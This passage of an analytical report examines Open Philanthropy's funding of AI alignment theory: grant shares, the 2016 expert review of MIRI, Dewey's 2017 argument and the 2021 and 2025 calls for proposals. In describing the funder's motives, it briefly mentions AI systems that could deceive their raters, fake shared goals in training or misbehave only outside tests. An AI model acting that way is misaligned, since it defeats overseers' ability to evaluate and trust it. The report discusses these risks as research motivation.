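The calculation assumes that all the smaller grants fall within these four years. The wide figure also includes about $2.9 million that Open Philanthropy filed outside technical AI safety, mostly under capacity building, but adding that money to the total would hardly change the percentage. Under all three definitions, theory was a very small part of the portfolio.

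The trend in theory's share of funding is much less certain than its level. Theory took about 6% of technical giving in 2022, when ARC received both its grants, and about 2% in 2025, when Aaronson and Timaeus received theirs. Funding for theory roughly doubled while the total grew sixfold. But the table contains no grant over $1 million from 2023 or 2024, so theory's share fell after 2022 and then partly recovered, and one extra grant of Aaronson's size in 2023 would have changed that pattern. If a shortage of staff time had been the main obstacle, theory's share should have risen as the team grew, and whether it did depends on which year the comparison starts from.

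A short period can mislead even more. The grants to Aaronson and Timaeus made up less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's public AI safety grants in 2025, which Manifund puts at about $400 million. But a 2025 snapshot of Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists only 25 grants, worth $29.6 million if Aaronson's is entered at its full value. The two account for 11% of that money, even though the list includes large policy grants such as $5.4 million to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, so the list alone could suggest that theory was doing well. Most of the year's growth went elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving wrote in its letter that a call for proposals helped the technical total triple.

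The theory grants that the staff approved were not small. The average technical grant in 2025 was under $800,000. The two Timaeus grants averaged about the same, and Aaronson's was more than twice as large. Theory's share of the funding was low because there were few theory grants, with Aaronson and Timaeus receiving three out of more than 200 grants.

### The change in 2026

Open Philanthropy gave far more to theory in 2026. Its $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute exceeds its total theory funding for the previous four years under the wide definition, though the institute aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety generally. Its $160 million for Resolution exceeds all its technical AI safety giving in 2025.

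The share of the Resolution grant that goes to theory is unknown. Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for scaling "rigorous alignment research" under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution plans both theoretical and experimental projects, any of which might fail. It expects theory to help it automate research by showing which of the many directions AI systems could pursue are worth the effort. It is recruiting both theorists who want to move quickly and experimenters who want more rigour. If theory receives only 5% of the money, that would be $8 million, about as much as everything in the table combined, while a third would be over $50 million.

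Open Philanthropy also moved quickly. *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (Pirate Wires, 2026) reports that Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. The founders were already known, having come from Timaeus and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Even so, a commitment this large is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that theory has little to offer for deep learning. Either the funder had changed its view by 2026, or it had never held that view about this kind of theory.

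### Why some theorists received money and others did not

Under the middle definition, Open Philanthropy's grants for theoretical work total $4.88 million, of which 97% went to ARC, Aaronson and Timaeus. The shutdown contest and Levinstein together received $155,000, or 0.06% of four years of technical giving. Counting all of the PIBBSS grants as agent foundations funding would raise that share to 0.8%, but this would be a large overcount.

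The simplest explanation is that the staff were sceptical of agent foundations in particular. ARC, Aaronson and Timaeus all study networks of the kind that companies train, and in describing Timaeus, Open Philanthropy stresses how training data and architecture determine how a model generalises. Agent foundations researchers do not promise to explain such networks. Scepticism about all theory fits the records less well, because staff who held that view would have been unlikely to give a complexity theorist a three-year grant.

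All three recipients do advanced mathematics, but that doesn't show that anyone on the staff could judge it, because a grantmaker can fund a mathematician without following the proofs. Aaronson was already well known in complexity theory and had worked at a leading AI company. Timaeus had no such reputation at first, but it had operated for more than a year by the time of its grants, and people who train neural networks can check at least some of its claims. Agent foundations has fewer of these signs of quality, so a team unable to judge theory could have produced this pattern of grants by funding the theorists who were easiest to vouch for.

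Small grants take more staff time per dollar, but Open Philanthropy made them on many other subjects, so the extra time did not rule theorists out. Six of the 25 grants in the 2025 snapshot were for $100,000 or less, including $18,548 for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities. Agent foundations had few organisations to expand, and the staff may have lacked time to build new ones. In its letter, Coefficient Giving calls building new organisations "far more labor intensive per dollar moved at the beginning" than expanding existing grantees.

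The best example of a division of labour between funders is Timaeus, which Manifund's regrantors funded first and Open Philanthropy funded later. If Open Philanthropy generally worked this way, it should sometimes have taken over the funding of agent foundations groups too, since smaller funders had supported them for years. It rarely did, either because no group grew large enough or because growth alone would not have persuaded it.

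A narrow blind spot would fit the same facts as scepticism about agent foundations. Staff probably knew the field existed, since Open Philanthropy had been MIRI's largest supporter and the groups it did fund share a community with agent foundations researchers. ILIAD, which runs conferences on mathematical alignment research for over 100 people, lists singular learning theory, agent foundations and debate among its topics. Anyone who followed Timaeus closely would have come across agent foundations and debate as well. A blind spot would have to lie in how staff assessed the work they came across, and grant records contain almost nothing about that.

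### What the database leaves out

Some of Open Philanthropy's grants are not public. Manifund, which estimated the funder's 2025 AI safety giving from the public database, noted that the total of unpublished grants was unknown. These grants would have to be very large to change the basic finding. For theory to have reached even 10% of technical giving from 2022 to 2025, Open Philanthropy would have had to make about $20 million in unpublished theory grants, four times the total under the middle definition. The uncertainty matters more for agent foundations, where one unpublished grant of $500,000 would quadruple the total.

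Money can also reach theorists through other organisations. Open Philanthropy has supported MATS, a research training programme once called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, since 2019, when it gave the programme's founders $250,000. Later support includes two grants totalling $3,382,029. If a scholar spent a few months on agent foundations, this money would have partly supported them, but the database would show it only as part of a grant for training. General support can instead lead readers to overcount theory funding, because the database gives a single sum for ARC, part of which paid for testing models.

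The grant records don't include the salaries of Open Philanthropy's own staff, so a count based on grants understates its support for conceptual work, such as the reports by Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. This has little effect on the figures for agent foundations or the theory of neural networks.

The way Open Philanthropy files its grants can also cause errors. Anyone who searched only the AI category would miss the 2025 PIBBSS grants and Atlas Computing. The grant to Tarsney and Knox appears under AI risk in Good Ventures' records but under global catastrophic risks in Open Philanthropy's own list. The two sets of records can differ on the size of a grant too. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* shows $6,243,750, 19% less than MIRI received, because the rest came from other donors. The database enters each grant once, under the date of the award,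 so all of Aaronson's $1.65 million counts towards 2025, although it pays for about $550,000 of research a year.

The most serious gap in Open Philanthropy's grants database is that it doesn't record rejections, so readers can't tell whether the staff turned a theorist away after a long investigation or the theorist never applied. For example, there is no known public Open Philanthropy grant to Simplex, a research group that looks for principled ways to control and align neural networks. But Astera's *Adam Shai* lists Shai, who co-leads Simplex, within Astera's Obelisk programme, so the group may have had less need to apply. MIRI is the main exception to this lack of information, because Open Philanthropy published detailed explanations of what it and its outside reviewers thought of the institute's research.

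## Expert reviews of theoretical research, 2016 to 2019

Open Philanthropy carried out its most thorough public examination of alignment theory in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI had worked on AI risk since 2000, at first as the Singularity Institute, but had done full-time technical research only since 2013. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had published a critique of it in 2012, and MIRI (2016) lists three more public exchanges between the two sides by early 2014. These conversations helped persuade Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk, but it found MIRI's research hard to assess because much of it belonged to no established academic field and few people had the background to judge it.

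### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. For example, nobody knows the digit of pi in position 10^100. A sensible person would give each digit a one in ten chance, but under standard probability theory the digit is already fixed, so the probability that it is 7 must be zero or one. The fifth dealt with reflective reasoning, or how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. A program that had to check a new version of itself before installing it would need this ability.

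Nick Beckstead, a programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation. He asked eight outside computer scientists, seven professors and a graduate student, whether the results were sound, new, difficult and useful for understanding reasoning. He asked Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would reduce the risk from AI. Two of the advisers read each of the four papers that MIRI had written up.

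The fifth result, on a method called logical induction, was still unpublished, and MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter for safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The five results were not necessarily MIRI's strongest. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers might achieve and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped write. The advisers also had similar research interests. MIRI pointed out that all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed safety research on machine-learning systems.

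### What the reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects the reviews that it could publish.

| Paper | Outside reviewers on how hard the work was | Advisers on its promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | About 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project at once | One thought it typical of safety research, the other less promising than usual |
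| *Inductive Coherence* | No estimate | Somewhere between no special relevance and less promising than usual |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | A couple of weeks for an expert, according to one; a day or two for a good graduate student, according to the other | Either no special relevance or less promising than usual |

The first paper used HOL, a logical system in which computers can check proofs. Its outside reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could reason about programs that check other programs, nested to any chosen depth. But the researchers had not yet tried the method on software that updates itself. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but doubted that future AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems.

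Reviewers were much less impressed by the other two papers. *Inductive Coherence* gives a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as it runs. One outside reviewer objected that the running time grows double-exponentially and that a user who stops early cannot tell how good the answer is. An adviser added that the guarantees would allow a system to be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing. This adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go and had already improved working systems. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence*, which concerns predictions whose outcomes arrive after ever longer delays, found gaps in the main proof but thought the authors could probably repair it.

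Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It likened the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. They also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that would bring about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

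Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. But it gave $500,000 for one year, although staff thought they could have defended any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. They credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, bringing people into the field and starting a second research agenda closer to machine learning. Open Philanthropy also intended part of the grant to recognise the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

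The staff and advisers recorded several doubts about their own verdict. They considered their view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it very possible that they had misunderstood the result. One outside reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were clever but lacked "real computer science sensibilities", and admitted having looked at their other papers only casually.

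Christiano was the most optimistic adviser and had thought about these subjects the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than the others. If so, a more expert panel might have judged the research more favorably, as the blind-spot explanation predicts. But people also tend to spend the most time on subjects they already find promising, and Christiano had worked with MIRI, so his optimism is only weak evidence that the other advisers were wrong.

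The review involved twelve reviewers, 100 hours of a programme officer's time and a day-long meeting, which is a lot of effort for a $500,000 grant and hard to reconcile with the idea that the staff had no time for theory. The staff also expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than most research they could support, and counted this as a reason to fund it themselves. The shortage of qualified judges fits the expertise variant of the capacity explanation, but in this case Open Philanthropy responded by finding outside reviewers, and gave money partly because its own judgement might be wrong.

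Open Philanthropy's staff also had reservations that went beyond the papers. They thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk, and they worried that MIRI's staff had little hands-on experience with machine learning. Their intuition was that safety research works best when closely tied to the most advanced machine learning. This could count against many theorists before anyone had read their work.

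### MIRI's reply

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed with much of the criticism and had predicted before the reviews began that they would be lukewarm. He had given *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good outside review, the HOL paper 10% and *Asymptotic Convergence* 8% (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*). He was broadly right about the first and last, but the HOL paper did much better than he expected. He had also said that serious technical flaws would surprise him. After the reviewer found gaps in the proof, Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

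MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence of the research's quality. But someone who knew the papers were weak would have made the same prediction, so MIRI's correct prediction doesn't show that the papers were good. Open Philanthropy replied that it saw no compelling alternative to the review beyond the conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

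Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior research fellow at MIRI, argued that difficulty was a poor measure of progress. He expected the techniques that end up in safe AI systems to have very simple cores, which would look obvious to anyone who had not spent years on the problem. This is a reasonable objection to judging a proof by how quickly a graduate student could have reproduced it. But the advisers were asked separately whether the results would help with AI risk, and his argument does not address their answers to that question.

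Soares also thought that reviewing the papers one at a time had hidden the main discovery. *Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations, so that claims known to exclude each other never have probabilities that add up to more than one. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives an algorithm for learning from patterns, such as how often a digit has appeared in pi so far. Soares considered neither algorithm interesting by itself. But the simplest ways of achieving the two goals proved incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which outside reviewers had not seen.

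Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed more deeply on two other questions. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning an AI system smarter than humans without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of transformative AI came first. Much of the case for particular problems rested on mathematical intuitions that he found very hard to convey.

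Soares had expected a gap in understanding with most of the advisers, because MIRI had not talked with them much about its reasons. The size of the gap with Dewey surprised him, since Dewey had worked with MIRI and had a background in alignment research. Midway through the review, Dewey drafted a summary of his understanding, which revealed many misunderstandings. Soares blamed himself for these, because he had tried to say which specific failure each line of research would prevent, although MIRI mostly didn't choose problems that way. MIRI had also submitted a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

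One critic of MIRI replied at the time that weak research was a better explanation than a gap in shared background, because it would be hard to find a more sympathetic reader than a former collaborator with 100 hours to spare. This is a strong point, but Soares's account of the misunderstandings suggests that the reviewer spent some of those hours on the wrong questions.

### Dewey's argument in 2017

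The following year Dewey published a case against expanding what he and MIRI called highly reliable agent design. This is the part of agent foundations that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. It includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and how an agent can trust a more powerful successor. Dewey was giving his personal view, and some of his colleagues and advisers disagreed with parts of it.

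He began by restating the case for the research:

1. Advanced AI systems will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many of them once they become capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could leave the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers should therefore develop such an account before they build the system.

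Soares called this a decent summary, though he wanted to change the third step. His point was that seemingly small early choices can make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. He also put less weight than Dewey on unforeseen problems. Dewey had therefore largely stated his opponents' case in terms they accepted, which is good evidence that his scepticism was informed.

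Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he thought there was only about a 25% chance that highly reliable agent design would apply to early advanced AI systems. The closest existing example of such a design was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer could run. He knew of no one who had used such a complete description to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. A practical system might also differ so much from the ideal that it would lose the ideal's useful properties.

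Dewey also gave weight to the lack of support among AI researchers. He would have expected more of them to recognise good basic science, even in an unfamiliar style. He considered whether MIRI's isolation from academia could explain their indifference, and thought it explained why few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory. But a few philosophers who had seriously studied that work thought highly of it, and he had no similar endorsements from AI researchers for the rest of the programme. Given both objections, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help people build aligned AI, if researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

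Dewey then lowered the figure to about 10%, because he expected another approach to solve most of the problem. He called it "learning to reason from humans" and based it heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system to reason in steps that match human examples or that people approve of. The system could then reach a disastrous decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system would also need to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously in them and ask people for guidance. Christiano argued that it would not need a perfect model of human values, since even a vague one should be enough to keep it from killing its users and to make it ask before acting.

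Dewey was about 75% confident that other research of this kind was more promising than highly reliable agent design. He thought the other research fitted current machine learning and that early failures would probably show researchers where they needed more theory. He accepted that some failures might not appear until a system was powerful enough to hide them. If learning from humans turned out to have serious problems, he would be more optimistic about MIRI's research but more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general.

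Dewey thought a 10% chance of significant help with such an important problem was enough reason to fund some of this research. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could put extra money to use, whereas most technical safety work also required a lot of staff time. But he thought this research would do less than other safety research to produce people who understood both machine learning and AI risk. He considered MIRI's size about right and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

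### Why support grew in 2017 and 2019

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, raising its annual support to two and a half times the previous level. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was interested in AI safety and comparably enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

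Most of the technical advisers' opinions still went against the research and, on balance, left Open Philanthropy sceptical of its value. But the staff now saw a much stronger case that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was conditional on MIRI raising a matching amount from others. The $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend.

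Open Philanthropy's staff changed their minds to some extent when they saw better results, which makes it less likely that they had simply closed their minds to agent foundations. But much also depended on finding the right reader. If that one researcher had been too busy to read the paper, MIRI might have waited another year for a decision and received much less.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) discusses the research less than earlier write-ups did, and describes the basic pros and cons as similar to theirs. It gives the amount of the 2019 grant as $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant and including money added in November. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount, as it later did for the 2020 grant.

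The committee consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that each member proposed how to divide a set budget among several large organisations in the effective altruism community, with the option of saving part of it for later. The average of these proposals determined the grants. MIRI was therefore competing with the other organisations, and a member could support it because of its people or its influence while doubting its mathematics. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was not vetting these organisations as closely as it would have liked, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them.

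The 2019 grant shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to keep funding MIRI despite its doubts about the research, but not that the technical advisers had changed their minds or that anyone had repeated the 2016 review. In 2016 the staff had planned a more thorough reassessment after two years, and said they would probably need a stronger case for the research, good results from the machine-learning agenda or some other new benefit before renewing. The review of logical induction partly met that test, but there is no further technical evidence in the short 2019 write-up.

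From 2016 to 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $14.6 million for MIRI's general support. The committee set $10.4 million of this, or 71%, so most of the funding for agent foundations was not set by the people who had examined it most closely. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to teams for capacity building and effective altruism. Agent foundations thus lost a source of support that had not depended on the technical staff finding the research convincing.

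### What carries over after 2020

The review and Dewey's argument are strong evidence of considered scepticism about one research agenda in 2016 and 2017, but much weaker evidence of scepticism about alignment theory in general. Reviewers saw five results from one institute, and none dealt with the internal workings of trained neural networks. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* objected to MIRI's way of doing theory but recommended other theoretical research on learning with limited computing power, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt.

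The grants made after 2022 fit this distinction, since the research of ARC, Aaronson and Timaeus avoids the main objection from 2016. The 2016 reviewers could not have known whether this research would produce useful results. The people choosing grants had also changed by then, and a new grantmaker might have relied on the old verdict without knowing how tentative it was.

Even for agent foundations, the earlier scepticism does not fully explain why the later grants were so small. Dewey wanted enough funding to keep gathering evidence on whether the research could apply to advanced AI, and to expose other researchers to it. Open Philanthropy made only a few small grants for agent foundations between 2022 and 2025, far below that level. If the staff were following Dewey's reasoning, something else must have reduced the amount.

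Open Philanthropy left most alignment theory to smaller funders partly because MIRI stopped looking for money. MIRI (2024) reports that it scaled back its alignment research ambitions while rethinking its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and that large donations in 2020 and 2021 meant it didn't need to raise more for some time. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus until about 2022, after which it turned to warning the public about superintelligence. The end of Open Philanthropy's large grants to MIRI is therefore not evidence of a new rejection. But MIRI's lack of need for money doesn't explain why other agent foundations researchers, who still needed it, received so little.

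### The 20-year condition in 2026

The 20-year period the advisers had in mind ends in 2036. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by then at 10% or more, so the advisers were describing a possibility that it took seriously but did not necessarily think likely. Ten years later, every leading AI system is based on deep learning, and transformative AI by 2036 looks far more likely than 10%.

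The advisers' reasoning implies that agent foundations is a worse investment than it seemed in 2016, because transformative AI now looks more likely to arrive early through deep learning. As an illustration, if the research would be ten times as valuable should transformative AI come later or by another method, raising the chance of early arrival through deep learning from 10% to 60% would cut the research's expected value by about half. Soares's hope that basic research might change which kind of AI came first has also become harder to defend, because developers have continued to build on deep learning.

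However, the advisers' consensus was a forecast about usefulness, and faster progress in AI does not prove it right. The forecast assumed both a short deadline and a particular kind of system. AI that can do mathematics could help theorists meet the deadline, but it would not make a theory of ideal agents apply to neural networks. Defenders of agent foundations can also reply that networks nobody fully understands are the danger MIRI warned about. By Dewey's own account, their case would strengthen if learning from humans ran into serious trouble.

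Yudkowsky later made a related charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, arguing that bad views about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. If the staff did expect AI too late, that should have made them favor agent foundations more in 2016, since the advisers thought the research least useful if AI came soon. His complaint about the risk of disaster is more relevant to this grant, because someone who thought the usual methods would almost certainly fail would have more reason to fund an approach with a 10% chance of helping.

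The 20-year condition has the opposite implication for the theory of neural networks, which becomes more relevant as deep learning looks more likely to produce transformative AI.

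## Calls for proposals and public statements: the reasons the funder gave

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an explanation of why it gave so little to alignment theory after 2020. Two open calls for technical proposals, in 2021 and 2025, come closest. Staff described the work they wanted to fund in both, and in 2025 they also named the subjects they would hold to a stricter standard. Later remarks by a senior member of staff and by the donors are about the organisation's grants in general.

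### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (October 2021) offered up to $1 million over two years for projects "that work with deep learning systems". Researchers could propose ways to measure and forecast risks, improve human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge, work out what happens inside neural networks, or make AI systems truthful and honest.

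In their section on risk, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal concentrated on advanced AI built from large neural networks and trained on people's judgements of its behaviour. They worried that people might be unable to judge complicated behaviour, and that a system might behave well in training while learning a goal that would cause harm later. Theorists of neural networks study the same dangers, so this description did not exclude their work.

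The range of solutions was narrower. Staff wanted methods that rely on human feedback throughout training. In a footnote, they also mentioned using features of a system's internals or training to argue that its goals would stay acceptable even when people could no longer supply feedback. ARC and other theorists of neural networks hope to do something similar. The footnote also allowed for methods that need no human feedback at all. An earlier draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), had described such methods as "not the focus".

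The footnote shows that the staff knew of the theoretical approach and thought it might work, but they didn't say why they left it aside. They might have doubted its prospects, had nobody qualified to judge it, or expected others to fund it.

The call did not mention research on idealised agents, even in a footnote. When Bergal and Beckstead asked for comments on the draft in *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP* (2021), one reader asked whether a later call would cover research that applied equally well to deep learning and other kinds of AI. Staff replied that the call was an experiment and that they were open to suggestions. They would also fund such research if it fell within the listed directions, but would judge it by how well it addressed the problems of deep learning. An agent foundations researcher could apply on those terms, but would probably lose to someone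 whose research had been about neural networks from the start.

The grant conditions also suited experiments better than theory. Applicants had to outline their steps, including any experiments, and grantees had to report progress every six months. Staff did not plan to renew the grants, although they might invite the best grantees to apply for larger and longer ones. A theorist who expected to spend four years on one problem would have had to present the first two years as a self-contained project.

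Some of the people behind the call knew agent foundations well. Beckstead had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI. Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* credits Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four technical advisers in that investigation, as a co-author of the direction on measuring risks. Their earlier conclusions probably influenced what they left out, which is modest evidence that scepticism explains the omission of agent foundations. However, neither cited the 2016 review as a reason.

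The choice of directions affected a lot of money. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $16.6 million in grants to 24 recipients, nearly all of them at universities. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on a project listed as "other". The entry doesn't show how much mathematics any of them proposed. Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical AI safety in 2022, so this call may have supplied as much as two-thirds of it. The share could be lower because Good Ventures updated the amount in May 2025, and the new figure may include later additions.

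### The 2025 call and its marks

The next general call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was much broader. Staff planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Researchers could start with a 300-word summary. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, so a request could be as small as one theorist's salary.

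Staff starred eight areas they were especially eager to fund. They put a dagger beside three others to flag a high bar, and advised anyone considering several areas to avoid the daggered ones and ideally choose a starred one. The other ten had no mark. The separate guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out the conditions for each area. Four of the 21 areas cover most of what this report counts as alignment theory.

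| Research area | Mark | Branch of theory | Main conditions and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Star | Theory of neural networks | Preferably in settings where ordinary sampling can check the answer |
| Theory of inductive biases | None | Theory of neural networks | Realistic assumptions, and claims that hold for real networks |
| Conceptual clarity about AI risk, including the nature of agency | Dagger | Conceptual work and agent foundations | Deep knowledge of earlier work; for agency, preferably some link to experiments |
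| New approaches to aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Any | A strong track record, a tractable problem and some real-world feedback |

Estimating rare misbehaviour is the low-probability estimation problem from ARC's heuristic arguments programme. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely to cause a failure and then corrects for that bias. If a model fails on one input in a billion and a researcher can make failures a million times as common, 10,000 samples will contain about ten failures, and dividing that rate by a million gives an estimate of the true rate. But the researcher has to know roughly which inputs to look for. The staff preferred activation extrapolation, which models the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how likely that activity is to produce the failure. It might work even when nobody can find an input that triggers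 the failure.

Staff qualified the star by calling this a favourite topic "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds". Even so, they probably wouldn't have starred it if they thought theory was irrelevant to deep learning. It is also one of the easiest theoretical topics for an outsider to judge, because they can check whether a new method predicts the failure rate better than the old one.

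Research on inductive biases asks why training produces one kind of network when many others would fit the same data. This matters for safety because a system that shares its developers' goals and one that only pretends to could give identical answers during training. The staff hoped that theorists could work out which one training was more likely to produce. They suggested studying how real networks depart from the idealised ones in singular learning theory, which Timaeus uses.

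To be eligible, theorists had to avoid relying on assumptions that would fail in realistic conditions, and to check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. The staff added that, for questions about today's language models, thorough experiments made more sense than mathematics wherever they were possible. But they said theory might become more necessary as AI advanced, because researchers would find it even harder to search all of a system's possible inputs or outputs and might have reason to distrust what it told them.

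This is good evidence that the staff's scepticism was considered, because they ranked experiments above theory by default and explained when that ranking should change. The scepticism was mild enough that a theorist of neural networks could have agreed with nearly all of it, as Scott Aaronson did when he accepted that theory would play a smaller part than experiment.

Staff wrote much less enthusiastically about agency, saying they "may also be interested" in questions such as how to recognise an agent, which superintelligent minds would keep the same goals after reflecting on them, and whether an AI system's goals can be separated from its beliefs. They considered progress on agency extremely difficult and detached from real AI systems, though they conceded this was partly because the research concerns powerful systems that do not exist yet. The guide links to writing by several researchers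 in or near agent foundations, including Nate Soares and Vanessa Kosoy, so staff knew of the field.

Some theory fell outside the list. Debate appears mainly as a method to stress-test in experiments and as a subject for essays, and none of the 21 areas covers the complexity theory behind it. Staff expected to fund some research outside the list but prioritized research within it. A complexity theorist who wanted to prove what a judge could learn from a debate would have had to apply as an exception or fit the work under another heading.

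### Why the staff thought superintelligence required theory

The staff wrote that they wanted safety techniques for AI agents at roughly human level, and techniques that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They expected many existing methods to fail for the more capable systems. For example, a sufficiently capable system might deceive the people who rate its behaviour, or recognise a test and misbehave only when it had a real opportunity.

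They did not think ordinary engineering would overcome these problems. They called for fundamental research toward "a more principled theory of the behavior of our AI systems", so that people could estimate how far to trust a system as it became more capable. They compared this with nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of well-tested theories rather than direct trial and error.

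This passage is hard to reconcile with general scepticism about theory, but it offers agent foundations little support. The staff thought that principled understanding might come from mathematics, but also from making networks more transparent, which is often experimental research. Both areas they grouped under "Trust from first principles" concern trained networks.

Theory has only two of the 21 areas on the list, neither of them flagged, which is less than one might expect if one of the funder's two aims required fundamental theory. Part of the reason may be that the staff expected fundamental research to take a long time to produce useful techniques. They also admitted that the list favoured subjects their evaluators knew, that it was not a ranking by importance, and that their priorities would probably change.

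That admission supports the expertise variant of the capacity explanation. It also points to a possible blind spot, since evaluators who know mostly experimental research will tend to list mostly that kind of research. But it doesn't show that the staff would have funded more theory if they had looked more closely. They were also aware of the bias, which gave them some protection against it.

### The two reasons for the high-bar flag

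The staff attached a similar warning to all three flagged areas, giving two reasons for the stricter standard. They wrote that agency, for example, was promising in the abstract but had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". They added that they might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones.

The remark about tractability is a judgement of the research, and it fits the scepticism explanation. It is independent of the main objection in the 2016 review, which was the advisers' doubt that solving MIRI's problems would help with deep learning. The staff in 2025 doubted that researchers would make much progress on questions of this kind.

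Defenders of agent foundations can reply that a few dozen people on small grants have not tested whether the problems are tractable. But MIRI worked on them full-time for most of a decade with millions of dollars, then scaled back its ambitions. That was a fair test of MIRI's programme, though it is weaker evidence about approaches MIRI never tried.

The remark about expertise fits the capacity explanation and suggests finding someone who can judge the proposals. It doesn't undermine the remark about the field's prospects, because staff who couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones could still see from outside that agency research had produced few results that other researchers used. Similarly, an investor can know that few drugs for a disease have succeeded without being able to assess a new molecule.

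The two reasons are also stronger together than separately. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert would approve 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, while a non-expert would approve 60% of good ones and 40% of bad ones. The table shows how many of the approved proposals would be good.

| Good proposals among all those submitted | Good share of approvals, non-expert reader | Good share of approvals, expert reader |
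|---|---|---|
| One in two | 60% | 89% |
| One in ten | 14% | 47% |

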